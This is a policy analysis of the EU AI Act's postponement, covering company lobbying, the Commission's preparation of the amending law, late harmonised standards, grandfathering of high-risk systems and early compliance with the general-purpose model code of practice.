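The company leaders' letter became public on 3 July 2025. It had 46 signatories at first, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. The list published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, which organised the letter, now has 58 names, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI company Mistral, as well as several trade associations. The signatories wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and the rules for general-purpose models, due a month after the letter.

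The signatories asked for a pause to give companies time to implement the rules and the EU time for "further simplification of the new rules". The second reason is direct evidence of intent because it openly links the delay to changes in the law's content. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* interprets the letter as supporting the Act's principles and objecting only to the mechanics. The wording allows that reading, but companies that only want to be ready on time don't need to ask for simpler rules.

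The signatories' interests varied. General Catalyst, an investment firm, leads the initiative. Mistral makes general-purpose models and would have gained directly from a pause in the rules for them, whereas Carrefour and Lufthansa are mainly users of AI. Alphabet and Meta did not sign. But *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Google was among the companies asking for a grace period to comply with the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary code that helps providers comply with the Act.

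Earlier that week, the heads of more than 30 start-ups had made a similar appeal, calling the Act a "rushed ticking time bomb" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Founders and investors who called on 1 July for a pause cited the late code of practice and a warning from the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, that Europe could fall behind (MLex, *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act*, 2025).

Opponents of a delay organised as well. More than 130 civil society organisations and trade unions called for an end to attempts to reopen the AI Act and the EU's privacy laws, according to Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*. Transparency International EU objected that the MEP in charge of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, had not declared her earlier work at Meta as a potential conflict of interest. The complaint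 about disclosure is fair, but it isn't evidence that Meta influenced the AI Act's dates.

### A refusal that left room for a delay

On 4 July, the day after the letter, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there was "no stop the clock, there is no grace period, there is no pause". According to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, Regnier was talking about the deadlines already in the law, and another spokesperson said that "all options remain open" for the coming package of digital amendments. Regnier's statement therefore left room for a later delay, although it sounds as firm as the health commissioner's refusal to give hen farmers more time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, had said she would decide by the end of August whether to pause the rules if standards were not ready. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry,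 European Commission not opening door* reported the refusal as applying "at this stage".

A company that followed all these statements could reasonably have concluded that a delay was quite likely. In the worked example from economic theory, a 40% chance of delay was enough to make waiting cheaper. The Commission's refusal therefore probably did little to make companies prepare.

After the refusal, the rules for general-purpose models started on 2 August as planned, and the standards bodies missed their second deadline for the high-risk standards. On 19 November, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which depended on those standards, but not the rules for general-purpose models. It also proposed giving providers of generative AI systems already on the market until February 2027 to start marking the systems' output, a duty that did not depend on the high-risk standards.

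Governments had also discussed a delay before the companies sent their letter. At a meeting of ministers on 5 June, Poland raised the idea of a pause and the Czech Republic called for a delay of at least two years. In their letter, the company leaders welcomed the "recent discussions" about postponement, so the letter can't have started the debate, though they may have lobbied the Polish and Czech governments privately before June.

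### What companies asked for and what they got

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with papers from technology companies and their associations. The two groups campaign against corporate lobbying and urged the Parliament to reject the proposals, so they had reason to emphasise the similarities. The quotations are still useful because they come from the industry's own papers. DigitalEurope, CCIA Europe and Dot Europe, which appear in the table below, are associations whose members include large American technology companies.

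| Request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause the high-risk rules for two years (company leaders) | Up to 16 or 12 months | 16 or 12 months |
| Start the high-risk rules at least 12 months after the standards (DigitalEurope) | 6 or 12 months after the Commission found standards or other support adequate, with a latest date | No link to standards |
| Set fixed dates (CCIA Europe) | No | Yes |
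| Pause the rules for general-purpose models (company leaders) | No | No |
| End registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk (DigitalEurope, Dot Europe) | Yes | No, registration simplified |

Companies got much of what they wanted on the high-risk dates and little on the other points. Getting a 16-month delay instead of 24 doesn't show that they lacked influence, because negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get. Legislators also left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged, which is better evidence that companies' influence was limited. Those rules affect the largest technology companies most directly, and at least some of the industry kept asking for a delay. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a lobby paper from spring 2026 in the German parliament's lobby register, recommends pausing the whole Act, including those rules,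 until at least August 2028.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance publicly attacked the EU for "excessive" regulation, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl believe that the Trump administration backed a year-long campaign to delay the AI Act. But American providers of general-purpose models got no relief from the rules written for them, which suggests that US pressure did not decide the outcome. American companies did gain something from the delay to the high-risk rules, since they also sell hiring software and other high-risk systems.

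The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of the eight changes examined by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl closely match industry positions. The eight cover privacy law as well as the AI Act. But dozens of companies and associations had sent in papers, so anyone who starts with a Commission proposal and looks for a paper that agrees with it will usually find one. The table only partly avoids this weakness in comparing texts. Listing all the industry's requests first and then counting how many succeeded would be more informative. The campaigners did draw some distinctions between industries, though, and concluded that insurers had mattered more than technology companies on automated decisions about people, such as loan refusals.

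Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have better evidence from an earlier fight over a law on the confidentiality of online communications. According to a court document they quote, Google said that it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" the law and had worked behind the scenes with other companies. A similar statement about the AI Act would be strong evidence of intent and action, but weaker evidence of effect, because a company may overrate its own success. Carpenter and Moss make a similar point about an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer predicted that America's new railway regulator would come to see things as the railways did. The letter proves only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected, though researchers have often cited it as proof of capture.

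### Counting meetings and money

Senior Commission officials have to publish their meetings with lobbyists, so several organisations have counted them. The totals differ, but in each count that separates businesses from other lobbyists, a large majority of the meetings were with businesses.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, business groups accounted for 84% of the meetings that 13 commissioners held in 2025, and civil society for 7.8%. The Good Lobby, which also campaigns against the simplification agenda, cites these figures in *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026). The news organisation Table.Media counted meetings with commissioners' close advisers and found a lower business share. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026) reports that companies accounted for 40% of those meetings, trade associations for 29% and NGOs for 16%, down from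 22% under the previous Commission.

The meeting counts for individual commissioners are hard to reconcile. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 184 meetings in 2025 for Valdis Dombrovskis, who is in charge of simplification, and 84 for Stéphane Séjourné, the industry commissioner. Public Affairs Council's *PAC Policy Insights April 2026* (2026) lists 138 for Dombrovskis and 408 for Séjourné from November 2024 to February 2026. That period includes all of 2025 but has fewer meetings for Dombrovskis, so the two sources must be counting different things. The Public Affairs Council serves professional lobbyists and uses its figures to advertise the information it offers them, which gives it a reason to make access look plentiful.

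All these figures probably understate contact with lobbyists, because lower-level officials do not have to disclose their meetings (Euronews, 2026). The totals also cover every subject. Corporate Europe Observatory found that steel, mining, nuclear energy and car companies were the most frequent visitors, and few of them will have come to discuss the AI Act. A more useful count would cover only meetings about the Act's dates held between the refusal in July and the proposal in November.

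It is also unclear what share would be fair. An official who wants to know what a rule costs has reason to talk to companies. But the people a hiring system might wrongly reject don't know they will be affected and have no trade association, so an official who mainly meets people who request meetings will hear little about them.

Spending figures have similar limits. The digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose by a third in two years, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. LobbyControl's *Big Business Spends More on Lobbying Than Ever* (2026), which includes only the biggest spenders, puts technology at €73 million a year, ahead of finance at about €67 million. Companies declare these budgets themselves and don't report how much they spend on each law. Part of the increase may reflect the number of digital laws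 the EU has passed or reopened.

### How the Commission prepared its proposals

The fullest record of how the Commission prepared a simplification proposal concerns the supply-chain due diligence law. Campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions and could inspect the Commission's files. She has no stake in how strict the law is, unlike the groups that count lobbying meetings.

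The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) describes three main failings in that case. The Commission skipped the impact assessment that its own rules normally require, and the only record of this decision was an email with no reason in it. In February 2025 it invited selected groups, mostly industry representatives, to two days of discussions, and could not explain how it had chosen them. It then gave its own departments less than 24 hours to comment on the draft, from a Friday evening to Saturday evening. The usual minimum is ten working days, or 48 hours in urgent cases.

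Anjinho called this, together with similar failings in two other cases on farming and migrant smuggling, maladministration. She also noted that the Commission's own documents described simplification as a "priority", which is not the same as an emergency.

The Commission replied that its rules on preparing laws are not binding and allow exceptions. It said it had to act quickly because companies would soon face the reporting duties, and that all the departments it consulted had commented in time. The point about speed has some merit, because for bank payments the EU adopted the delay only after the deadline had passed, and the late proposal confused the market.

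The Ombudsman found that industry had better access than others at an important moment. Her findings do not show that this access changed the result, and she did not judge whether the due diligence law deserved to be cut. Still, companies face less resistance when nobody has to publish an assessment of the likely harm or answer objections from other departments.

She did not examine the AI Act proposal, which the Commission prepared more openly. The slides it showed to the Council list three public consultations on the digital package, including one on AI, along with a call for evidence and a panel of small firms, so opponents of a delay at least had a chance to object. The AI proposal had no impact assessment, but that is a poor indicator of capture. The 2023 extension for medical devices had none either, and it addressed a real problem, since thousands of certificates were about to expire.

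The Commission also prepared through less open meetings. It held "implementation dialogues", in which commissioners ask how existing rules work in practice, and "reality checks" with people who apply those rules. According to the European Commission's *Implementation Dialogues*, the dialogues include civil society and public authorities. Both groups do take part, but in Corporate Europe Observatory's count, businesses made up 71% of participants and civil society 11%. Of 22 reality checks, seven involved only businesses.

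In June 2026 the European Ombudsman closed her inquiry after the Commission promised to record and explain future exceptions. In her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she still saw a risk that "urgent" law-making would become the norm, partly because the Commission wants to treat "political context" as a ground for urgency. ClientEarth, an environmental group and one of the complainants, said the dialogues and reality checks gave large lobbies too much weight.

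### When companies disagree

The deforestation law fits the charge of capture less well, because Ferrero, Mars, Nestlé and other companies that had already paid for their preparations publicly opposed its second delay. The Commission blamed that delay on its own database.

The definition of capture allows for this, since part of an industry can capture a rule at the expense of the rest. But the critic then has to identify that part and show what it did. It would be better to examine the exemption for books and other printed products than the delay, because the exemption has a small and obvious group of beneficiaries and did nothing to fix the database.

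A provider of hiring software that was ready for August 2026 would have the same grievance as Nestlé. The AI Act's delay favours companies that didn't prepare over those that did, so calling it a victory for "industry" is misleading. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, raised a related concern in 2025. He accepted a delay but warned that a long one could deprive the Act of "the momentum it needs to work".

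### Other reasons for the delay

The simplest explanation for the AI Act's postponement is that the standards were late. The timing fits, since the Commission proposed the delay three months after the second missed deadline. This also explains why the rules for general-purpose models weren't postponed, since they rely on the code of practice published in July 2025 rather than on harmonised standards.

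But the Commission could have responded to the late standards by writing common specifications instead of choosing a delay. Lobbying may have made postponement look like the easier option. Companies also supply many of the experts who write standards, so in principle they could have slowed the work on purpose, though Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl do not accuse them of that in their analysis.

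The governments that asked for more time had their own reasons, since several had not yet named the authorities that would supervise the rules. Their requests don't fully explain the decision, because governments disagreed about how far to go, according to Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm that advises companies on such rules.

The third explanation is the political shift towards competitiveness, which began in 2024, well before the letter. The European Commission set a target of cutting administrative burdens by 25%, and by 35% for small firms. That shift helps explain changes unrelated to standards, such as the weaker duty to train staff.

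Companies may have helped cause that turn. Carpenter and Moss discuss "cultural capture", in which officials come to see problems as the industry does, sometimes without noticing. They require the same proof as for any other kind of capture, which is that companies deliberately brought about the change in opinion and that it harmed the public. A general change of mood after an election and several years of weak growth does not meet that standard.

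Late standards and the political shift are enough to explain why the high-risk dates moved. Lobbying is a better explanation for the proposal to end registration, because the lack of standards did not justify it and two technology associations had asked for it. Legislators rejected the proposal.

### Whether the public lost

Proving capture also requires a measure of the public interest. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using what legislators intended when they passed the law. The AI Act of 2024 set August 2026 as the date when the rules for most high-risk systems would apply, so any delay departs from the legislators' plan. But they also intended companies to have standards to work from, and the Commission had asked for those by April 2025, about 15 months before the rules were due to apply.

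The second reading can be tested by comparing the postponement with the delay in the standards. A 16-month postponement restores the original preparation time if the standards arrive 16 months late, in about August 2026. If they had come sooner, companies would have had more time with them than legislators first planned. If they come later, companies will have less, even with the postponement. When the Commission made its proposal, the standards were already seven months late and nobody could be sure when they would be ready.

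In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. She calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time. She objects that the rules were postponed without being fixed, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory objects to the postponement itself. Better lobbying records could not settle this disagreement, because it is about how strict the rules should be.

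## What the record predicts for high-risk AI systems

The wireless device rules are an encouraging precedent for the AI Act. Late standards delayed both laws, and the wireless rules then started on their new date. But the AI Act's delay also resembles less successful ones, such as the second deforestation delay. Both became law only days before the old deadline, came with cuts to the rules and didn't require companies to do anything with the extra time.

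### How the delay compares with earlier ones

| | High-risk AI systems | Wireless devices | Medical devices (2023) | Card payments | Deforestation (second delay) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main official reason | Late standards and national authorities | Late standards | Too few notified bodies, slow manufacturers | Unprepared merchants and banks | Inadequate database |
| Extra time | 16 or 12 months | 12 months | About 3½ or 4½ years | 15 months | 12 months |
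| Notice before the old date | 9 days | 9 months | 14 months | 3 months | 1 week |
| Steps companies had to take meanwhile | None | None | Apply for a certificate, sign a contract | Set actions and progress reports | None |
| Content cut in the same law | Yes | No | Almost none | No | Yes |
| Outside certifiers needed | For biometric systems and many products | Only where standards fall short | Yes | No | No |
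| Outcome | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 | Started on the new date | Not due yet | Ended on the new date | Due on 30 December 2026 |

Required interim steps seem to have helped in two of the earlier cases. Device manufacturers rushed to apply before their application cut-off, and payment supervisors learned from progress reports which firms were behind. The wireless rules started on time without interim steps, but manufacturers needed only three standards and had them six months before the rules began to apply.

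### What the law requires before December 2027

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets several interim dates, but none requires a provider of high-risk AI systems to apply for anything, register a system or report progress.

| Date | Who must act | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission | Publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
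| 2 August 2027 | Commission | Specify which AI Act duties can be limited because a product law protects people equally well |
| 2 August 2027 | Governments | Have a regulatory sandbox running |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission | Publish guidance and a template for monitoring systems after sale |
| 28 January 2028 | Notified bodies under product laws | Apply for designation under the AI Act |

Some of this help will come late. Providers need a monitoring plan as part of their technical documentation, but the template for it may arrive only three months before the Annex III rules start. The 2024 version of the Act required the template six months before the start. It also required guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and legislators later listed late guidance among their reasons for postponing the rules.

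The law makes one kind of early preparation easier. Providers may already use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias in a high-risk system if they follow strict safeguards. A hiring software company can therefore test whether its program treats groups differently before December 2027.

A condition like the one for medical devices would not have worked for most Annex III systems, because their providers assess the systems themselves and have no notified body to apply to. Legislators could instead have required, for example, an entry in the EU's database of AI systems by early 2027. This would have put little burden on providers, and authorities would have learned how many systems they will have to supervise.

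### One standard finished

CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines for the high-risk standards, April and August 2025, but the second miss is not much evidence of further delays. In April 2025 they had already said that the remaining steps would probably take much of 2025 and, for some standards, part of 2026, Euronews reported. The Commission still set the August deadline two months later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

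In October 2025 the standards bodies shortened their procedure. National members normally comment and vote on a draft in a public enquiry, then hold a final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the bodies can now skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive. In that case, comments from the enquiry are not addressed until the standard's next version.

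The shorter procedure saves time but could make the first versions of the standards worse. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith's account of the first enquiry, notes that 17 partner organisations can comment, including the European trade union confederation and the network of equality bodies. Those groups are among the most likely to spot a problem with hiring software, and under the shorter procedure their comments may not affect the version companies use in 2027. Several members of the drafting committee warned that the change could undermine consensus, according to CMS. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman also asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

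The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission checks the substance of every standard before citing it in the Official Journal (European Commission, *General FAQ*). It cited EN 18286 on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity only for the quality management duty. The provider still has no harmonised standard for judging whether its hiring program is accurate enough or its training data good enough.

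In July 2026 the drafting committee was developing 35 other documents, not all of them for the AI Act. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's official standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and dataset quality. The drafts on risk management and logging went out for enquiry in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)).

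The first standard took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation. Applying that interval to the other standards gives a rough timetable for them.

| | Quality management (actual) | Risk management and logging (estimate) | Slowest draft that would still be cited by 2 December 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enquiry starts | 30 October 2025 | May 2026 | 18 December 2026 |
| Standard published | July 2026 | About February 2027 | September 2027 |
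| Cited in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | April or May 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Time left before the Annex III rules start | 13½ months | About 7 months | None |

On this estimate, the delay has fully made up for the lateness of the quality management standard. The Commission originally wanted the standards about 15 months before the rules applied, and this one came out 16 months before the new date. The risk management and logging standards would come out about ten months before it, less time than companies were originally meant to have. Any draft whose enquiry starts after mid-December 2026 would probably come too late.

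A single standard is a weak basis for a forecast. The standard on bias could take longer, because measuring bias is probably more contentious than describing a company's procedures. The Commission could also cite a standard with restrictions, as it did for wireless devices. But later drafts might go faster, now that the committee has been through the shorter procedure once.

The rules for products start eight months later, but product makers depend more heavily on whichever standard is finished last. If even one standard is missing and no common specification replaces it, a toy maker can't use the assessment procedure that requires no notified body.

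### Certifiers, authorities and companies

The shortage of notified bodies that delayed medical devices should matter much less for Annex III, where only biometric systems can need a certificate. It could matter more for AI in products. The amending law lets notified bodies that already certify products also assess the AI in them, if their government has checked that they meet certain requirements on independence and competence. A recital limits this power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, six months before the rules for products start. A body that applied for designation at the last moment could then not assess AI until its government had approved it. The article itself sets a date for applying but no end to the power, so this gap may only reflect unclear drafting.

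If the gap is real, it could be serious. Nearly six years after the EU adopted its medical device law, governments had designated only 36 notified bodies. The AI Act's procedure should be quicker, because a body can reuse documents from earlier designations and in some cases make a single application under both laws. But many of the same organisations would have to do the work, and those that certify medical devices have recently been losing assessors.

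Governments were supposed to have national authorities in place by August 2025, and some were almost a year late when the EU postponed the rules. An authority that opens in late 2027 might have the legal power to fine a company before it has the staff to examine the company's software.

The amending law moves some of this work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office supervises a hiring program if the same company developed the general-purpose model behind it, while a national authority supervises a similar program that a start-up builds on another company's model. Having a few well-staffed supervisors could help, as central organisations did for payments. Under the law, the office should have adequate staff and money, but the EU's budget procedure determines the amount.

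Companies' readiness is the hardest part to judge because there are few certificates to count. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how they were dealing with the coming standards. Interviews can explain what companies find difficult, but 23 leading developers can't represent all the companies that sell high-risk systems. The interviews also took place more than a year before the deadline was postponed, so they can't show how companies responded to the delay.

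It would be useful for researchers to ask the same companies the same questions before and after July 2026, with separate questions about work that doesn't depend on standards, such as listing the AI systems a company sells. If that work slowed after the postponement, companies probably relaxed because of the later deadline. If only the testing of accuracy and bias stalled, missing standards would be the more likely cause. Surveys by firms that sell compliance advice call for some caution, because those firms benefit when companies feel unprepared.

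### A hiring system sold in March 2027

The grandfathering cut-off in Article 111 moved with the deadline, so the delay will permanently exempt some AI systems from the high-risk rules unless someone significantly changes their design.

Suppose a company first sells a program that ranks job applicants in March 2027.

| Situation | Under the original date | Under the new date |
| --- | --- | --- |
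| Private employers buy it and the design stays the same | Must comply from the first sale | Exempt, with no end date |
| The program is meant for public authorities | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| The company significantly redesigns it in 2029 | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply from the redesign |
| The company first sells it in January 2028 instead | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply from the first sale |

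In the first situation, the company could still sell identical copies to new customers in 2031. Employers using the program would also be exempt from the Act's high-risk duties, such as having a competent person oversee it, because the exemption covers "operators", which includes both them and the company that made the program. The Act's bans and older laws on discrimination and personal data would still apply.

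One lawful sale is enough for the exemption, so a provider that sells a single copy in November 2027 could have the same exemption as a competitor with a thousand customers. The rule works well for lifts and toys but less well for software that customers use online, which has no obvious units and changes all the time.

Frequent changes should also limit the exemption, but the law is vague about how much change ends it. One recital exempts a system as long as its design "remains unchanged", but the article ends the exemption only after a significant change. A recital in the 2024 Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment. An exempt system never had such an assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change with. It is unclear, for example, whether retraining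 the hiring program on two more years of applications would end its exemption.

The rule could discourage improvements. If the company finds that its program ranks older applicants too low, a thorough fix might count as a significant change and make the program subject to all the high-risk duties. A small adjustment would be cheaper but might solve only part of the problem.

How long the effect lasts depends on how often companies redesign their systems. Suppose companies first sell 240 high-risk systems during the 16 extra months. If they significantly redesign a third of the remaining exempt systems each year, 71 will still be exempt after three years. If they redesign only a tenth each year, 175 will be. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable count of the real ones.

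Legislators could have postponed the duties but kept August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption, much as they kept the deforestation law's cut-off for clearing land. The hiring program would then have had to comply by December 2027.

### The proposal on medical devices

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Makers of products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, as part of the product's usual conformity assessment. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act doesn't apply, and the EU is supposed to add matching requirements to the product laws. The amending law moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

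According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Commission's December 2025 proposal would do the same for medical devices and diagnostics. The effect on patients would depend on what the EU adds to the device laws, and when. An AI system that reads X-rays would still need clinical evidence, but without a deadline for equivalent requirements like the one for machinery, there might be no specific rules on matters such as logging or biased training data.

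The Commission's proposal would also, less visibly, remove some devices from the high-risk category by allowing more medical software into the lowest device class, where manufacturers assess their own products. Most medical software, including most apps that patients use to manage their own illness, is currently in a class that requires outside assessment by a notified body. A medical device with AI counts as high-risk only if it needs such an assessment, so software in the lowest class would fall outside the high-risk rules even if devices stayed in Section A.

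Software for "serious" or "critical" situations would stay in the higher classes, but Baker McKenzie thinks these words are too open to interpretation. The maker of an app that gives dietary advice to people with diabetes might reasonably argue for or against a higher class.

The Commission expects the Parliament and the Council to adopt the device changes by the second quarter of 2027. Most would apply about six months later, around the end of 2027, well before the AI rules for products start in August 2028. Until the vote, makers of AI devices have good reason to put off work on the AI Act's requirements. In the earlier example, even a modest chance of never having to comply made waiting much more attractive.

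Toys, lifts and other products in Section A could also end up with fewer AI Act duties. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify, by delegated act, which duties can be limited because a product law already gives equal protection, but it must not reduce the overall level of protection. Much will depend on how strictly the Commission judges whether two rules are equivalent.

### Who welcomed the delay and who objected

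Banks, which use AI to score loan applicants, welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). Their relief is only partial, because since August 2026 they have had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot.

Some civil society groups see the amending law as a retreat from consumer and human rights. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, describes their criticism in *EU AI Act implementation*, an article for the AI research project ALFIE. He thinks the law gave business lobbyists the timing they wanted but also included measures against real abuses, such as sexual deepfakes.

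Raposo makes the opposite complaint, that the law left overly demanding requirements in place, and this fits Annex III systems fairly well. A provider of hiring software will face almost the same requirements on data, documentation and human oversight in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026, although smaller companies can use simpler paperwork.

Her description of the changes as cosmetic is less accurate for products. The high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, fewer components count as safety components, and the Commission can limit further duties. The law changed most for industrial products. According to ALFIE, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had complained that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI.

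The campaigners' concern about weaker protection therefore applies most strongly to products. For hiring and credit scoring, the main loss is that the rules don't apply during the delay and that Article 111 exempts some systems from them afterwards.

### What would point to each outcome

Earlier cases suggested that the EU keeps a deadline when doing so won't suddenly take existing products away from people. The AI Act is evidence against that explanation, or at least shows that late standards can outweigh it. The 2024 Act let systems sold before August 2026 stay on sale, but the EU moved that date anyway. The December 2027 deadline has the same exemption, which should make the EU more likely to keep it if the explanation is right.

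A second delay would need a new law. The last one took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, and at that pace the Commission would have to propose another by 27 March 2027. But legislators postponed the deforestation rules in under three months and the sustainability rules in about seven weeks, so a proposal as late as mid-October 2027 could still take effect in time.

| By | Sign | What it would suggest |
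| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 December 2026 | The drafts on bias and datasets are in public enquiry | Most standards could arrive before the Annex III rules, though some only just |
| End of March 2027 | The Commission has proposed another change of date | A second delay is likely |
| June 2027 | The Official Journal has cited the risk management and logging standards | The Annex III rules will probably start on time |
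| June 2027 | Quality management is still the only cited standard | Pressure for a second delay, or for common specifications |
| End of June 2027 | Legislators have moved medical devices to Section B with no date for equivalent requirements | Thinner rules for medical AI |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission limits many AI Act duties for products | Thinner rules, unless the product laws really do protect people equally well |
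| Mid-October 2027 | The Commission has made no proposal to move the date | The Annex III rules will almost certainly start on time |
| 28 January 2028 | Few notified bodies have applied for designation | A delay to the rules for products |

The Annex III rules have perhaps a 60% chance of starting on 2 December 2027. The most similar earlier rules started on time, few providers need a certificate, and the standards bodies are making progress. But several standards will probably be late even for the new date, and legislators have already accepted late standards as a reason for postponement once. If the risk management and logging standards are cited by June 2027 and the Commission has not proposed another delay, the chance would rise to about 85%. If quality management is still the only cited standard then, it would fall to about 35%. These estimates are judgements from a handful of cases,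 and another political shift could easily make them wrong.

The rules for high-risk systems could start on time and still work poorly. If national authorities are short of staff in December 2027, companies might in effect get an enforcement grace period that legislators did not approve. The number of inspections and information requests in the first half of 2028 would be the earliest evidence of this.

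The date for products is less certain, with roughly an even chance of holding, because it also depends on notified bodies and on the slowest standard. Requirements are also more likely to be reduced for products than for Annex III systems. The Commission has already proposed this for medical devices, and machinery is a precedent. But when legislators moved machinery in July 2026, they did not move medical devices, even though the Commission had made its proposal seven months earlier. They may have wanted to deal with devices in the device law, so the vote expected by mid-2027 will be a better guide to their intentions.

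## What the record predicts for frontier models

The EU's July 2026 amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose AI models, although company leaders had asked for a pause there too. Developers of frontier models still got some relief, because the Commission could not punish violations during the rules' first year. That year ended in August 2026, so there is already some evidence of how companies used it.

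### The duties and their dates

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information about it for authorities and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back* says this involves assessing the risks, attacking the model on purpose to find weaknesses, keeping it secure and reporting serious incidents.

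| When the model went on the EU market | Duties bind from | Commission can enforce from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | Day of release | 2 August 2026 |
| Since 2 August 2026 | Day of release | Day of release |

Models released before August 2025 have a transition period. The duties already applied to models released in the following year, but during that year the Commission could not enforce them or compel companies to answer its questions. A company that has not yet published the summary for one of these later models is therefore in breach.

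The AI Office spent the year helping companies and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission also planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, 2025). But in August 2026 the Commission said the panel had only recently held its first meeting, so this substitute for enforcement was probably not working for most of the year either.

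### Who signed the code of practice

The code of practice has three chapters explaining how to meet these duties, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission says that for signatories it will focus on whether they follow the code, while other companies have to show compliance another way.

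The safety chapter names four risks that companies must always manage: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that companies must also write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it.

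About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Euronews reported in August 2025. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026. By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the eight companies no longer listed was a leading model developer.

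Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to meet the transparency and copyright duties in its own way. No prominent Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list of signatories.

### A year without fines

The training summary is the easiest duty for outsiders to check, because it has to be public. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its third series around the start of December. All three had signed the code, but none published a summary that came close to the official template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes the sentence or short paragraph that each company offered instead.

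Open Future, which campaigns for more transparency, suspected the companies were "buying time" until enforcement began and waiting for someone else to go first. It also suggested they might not want to reveal how similar their training data was.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content and scored them on up to 242 points (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The summary from the Swiss research project behind the Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%.

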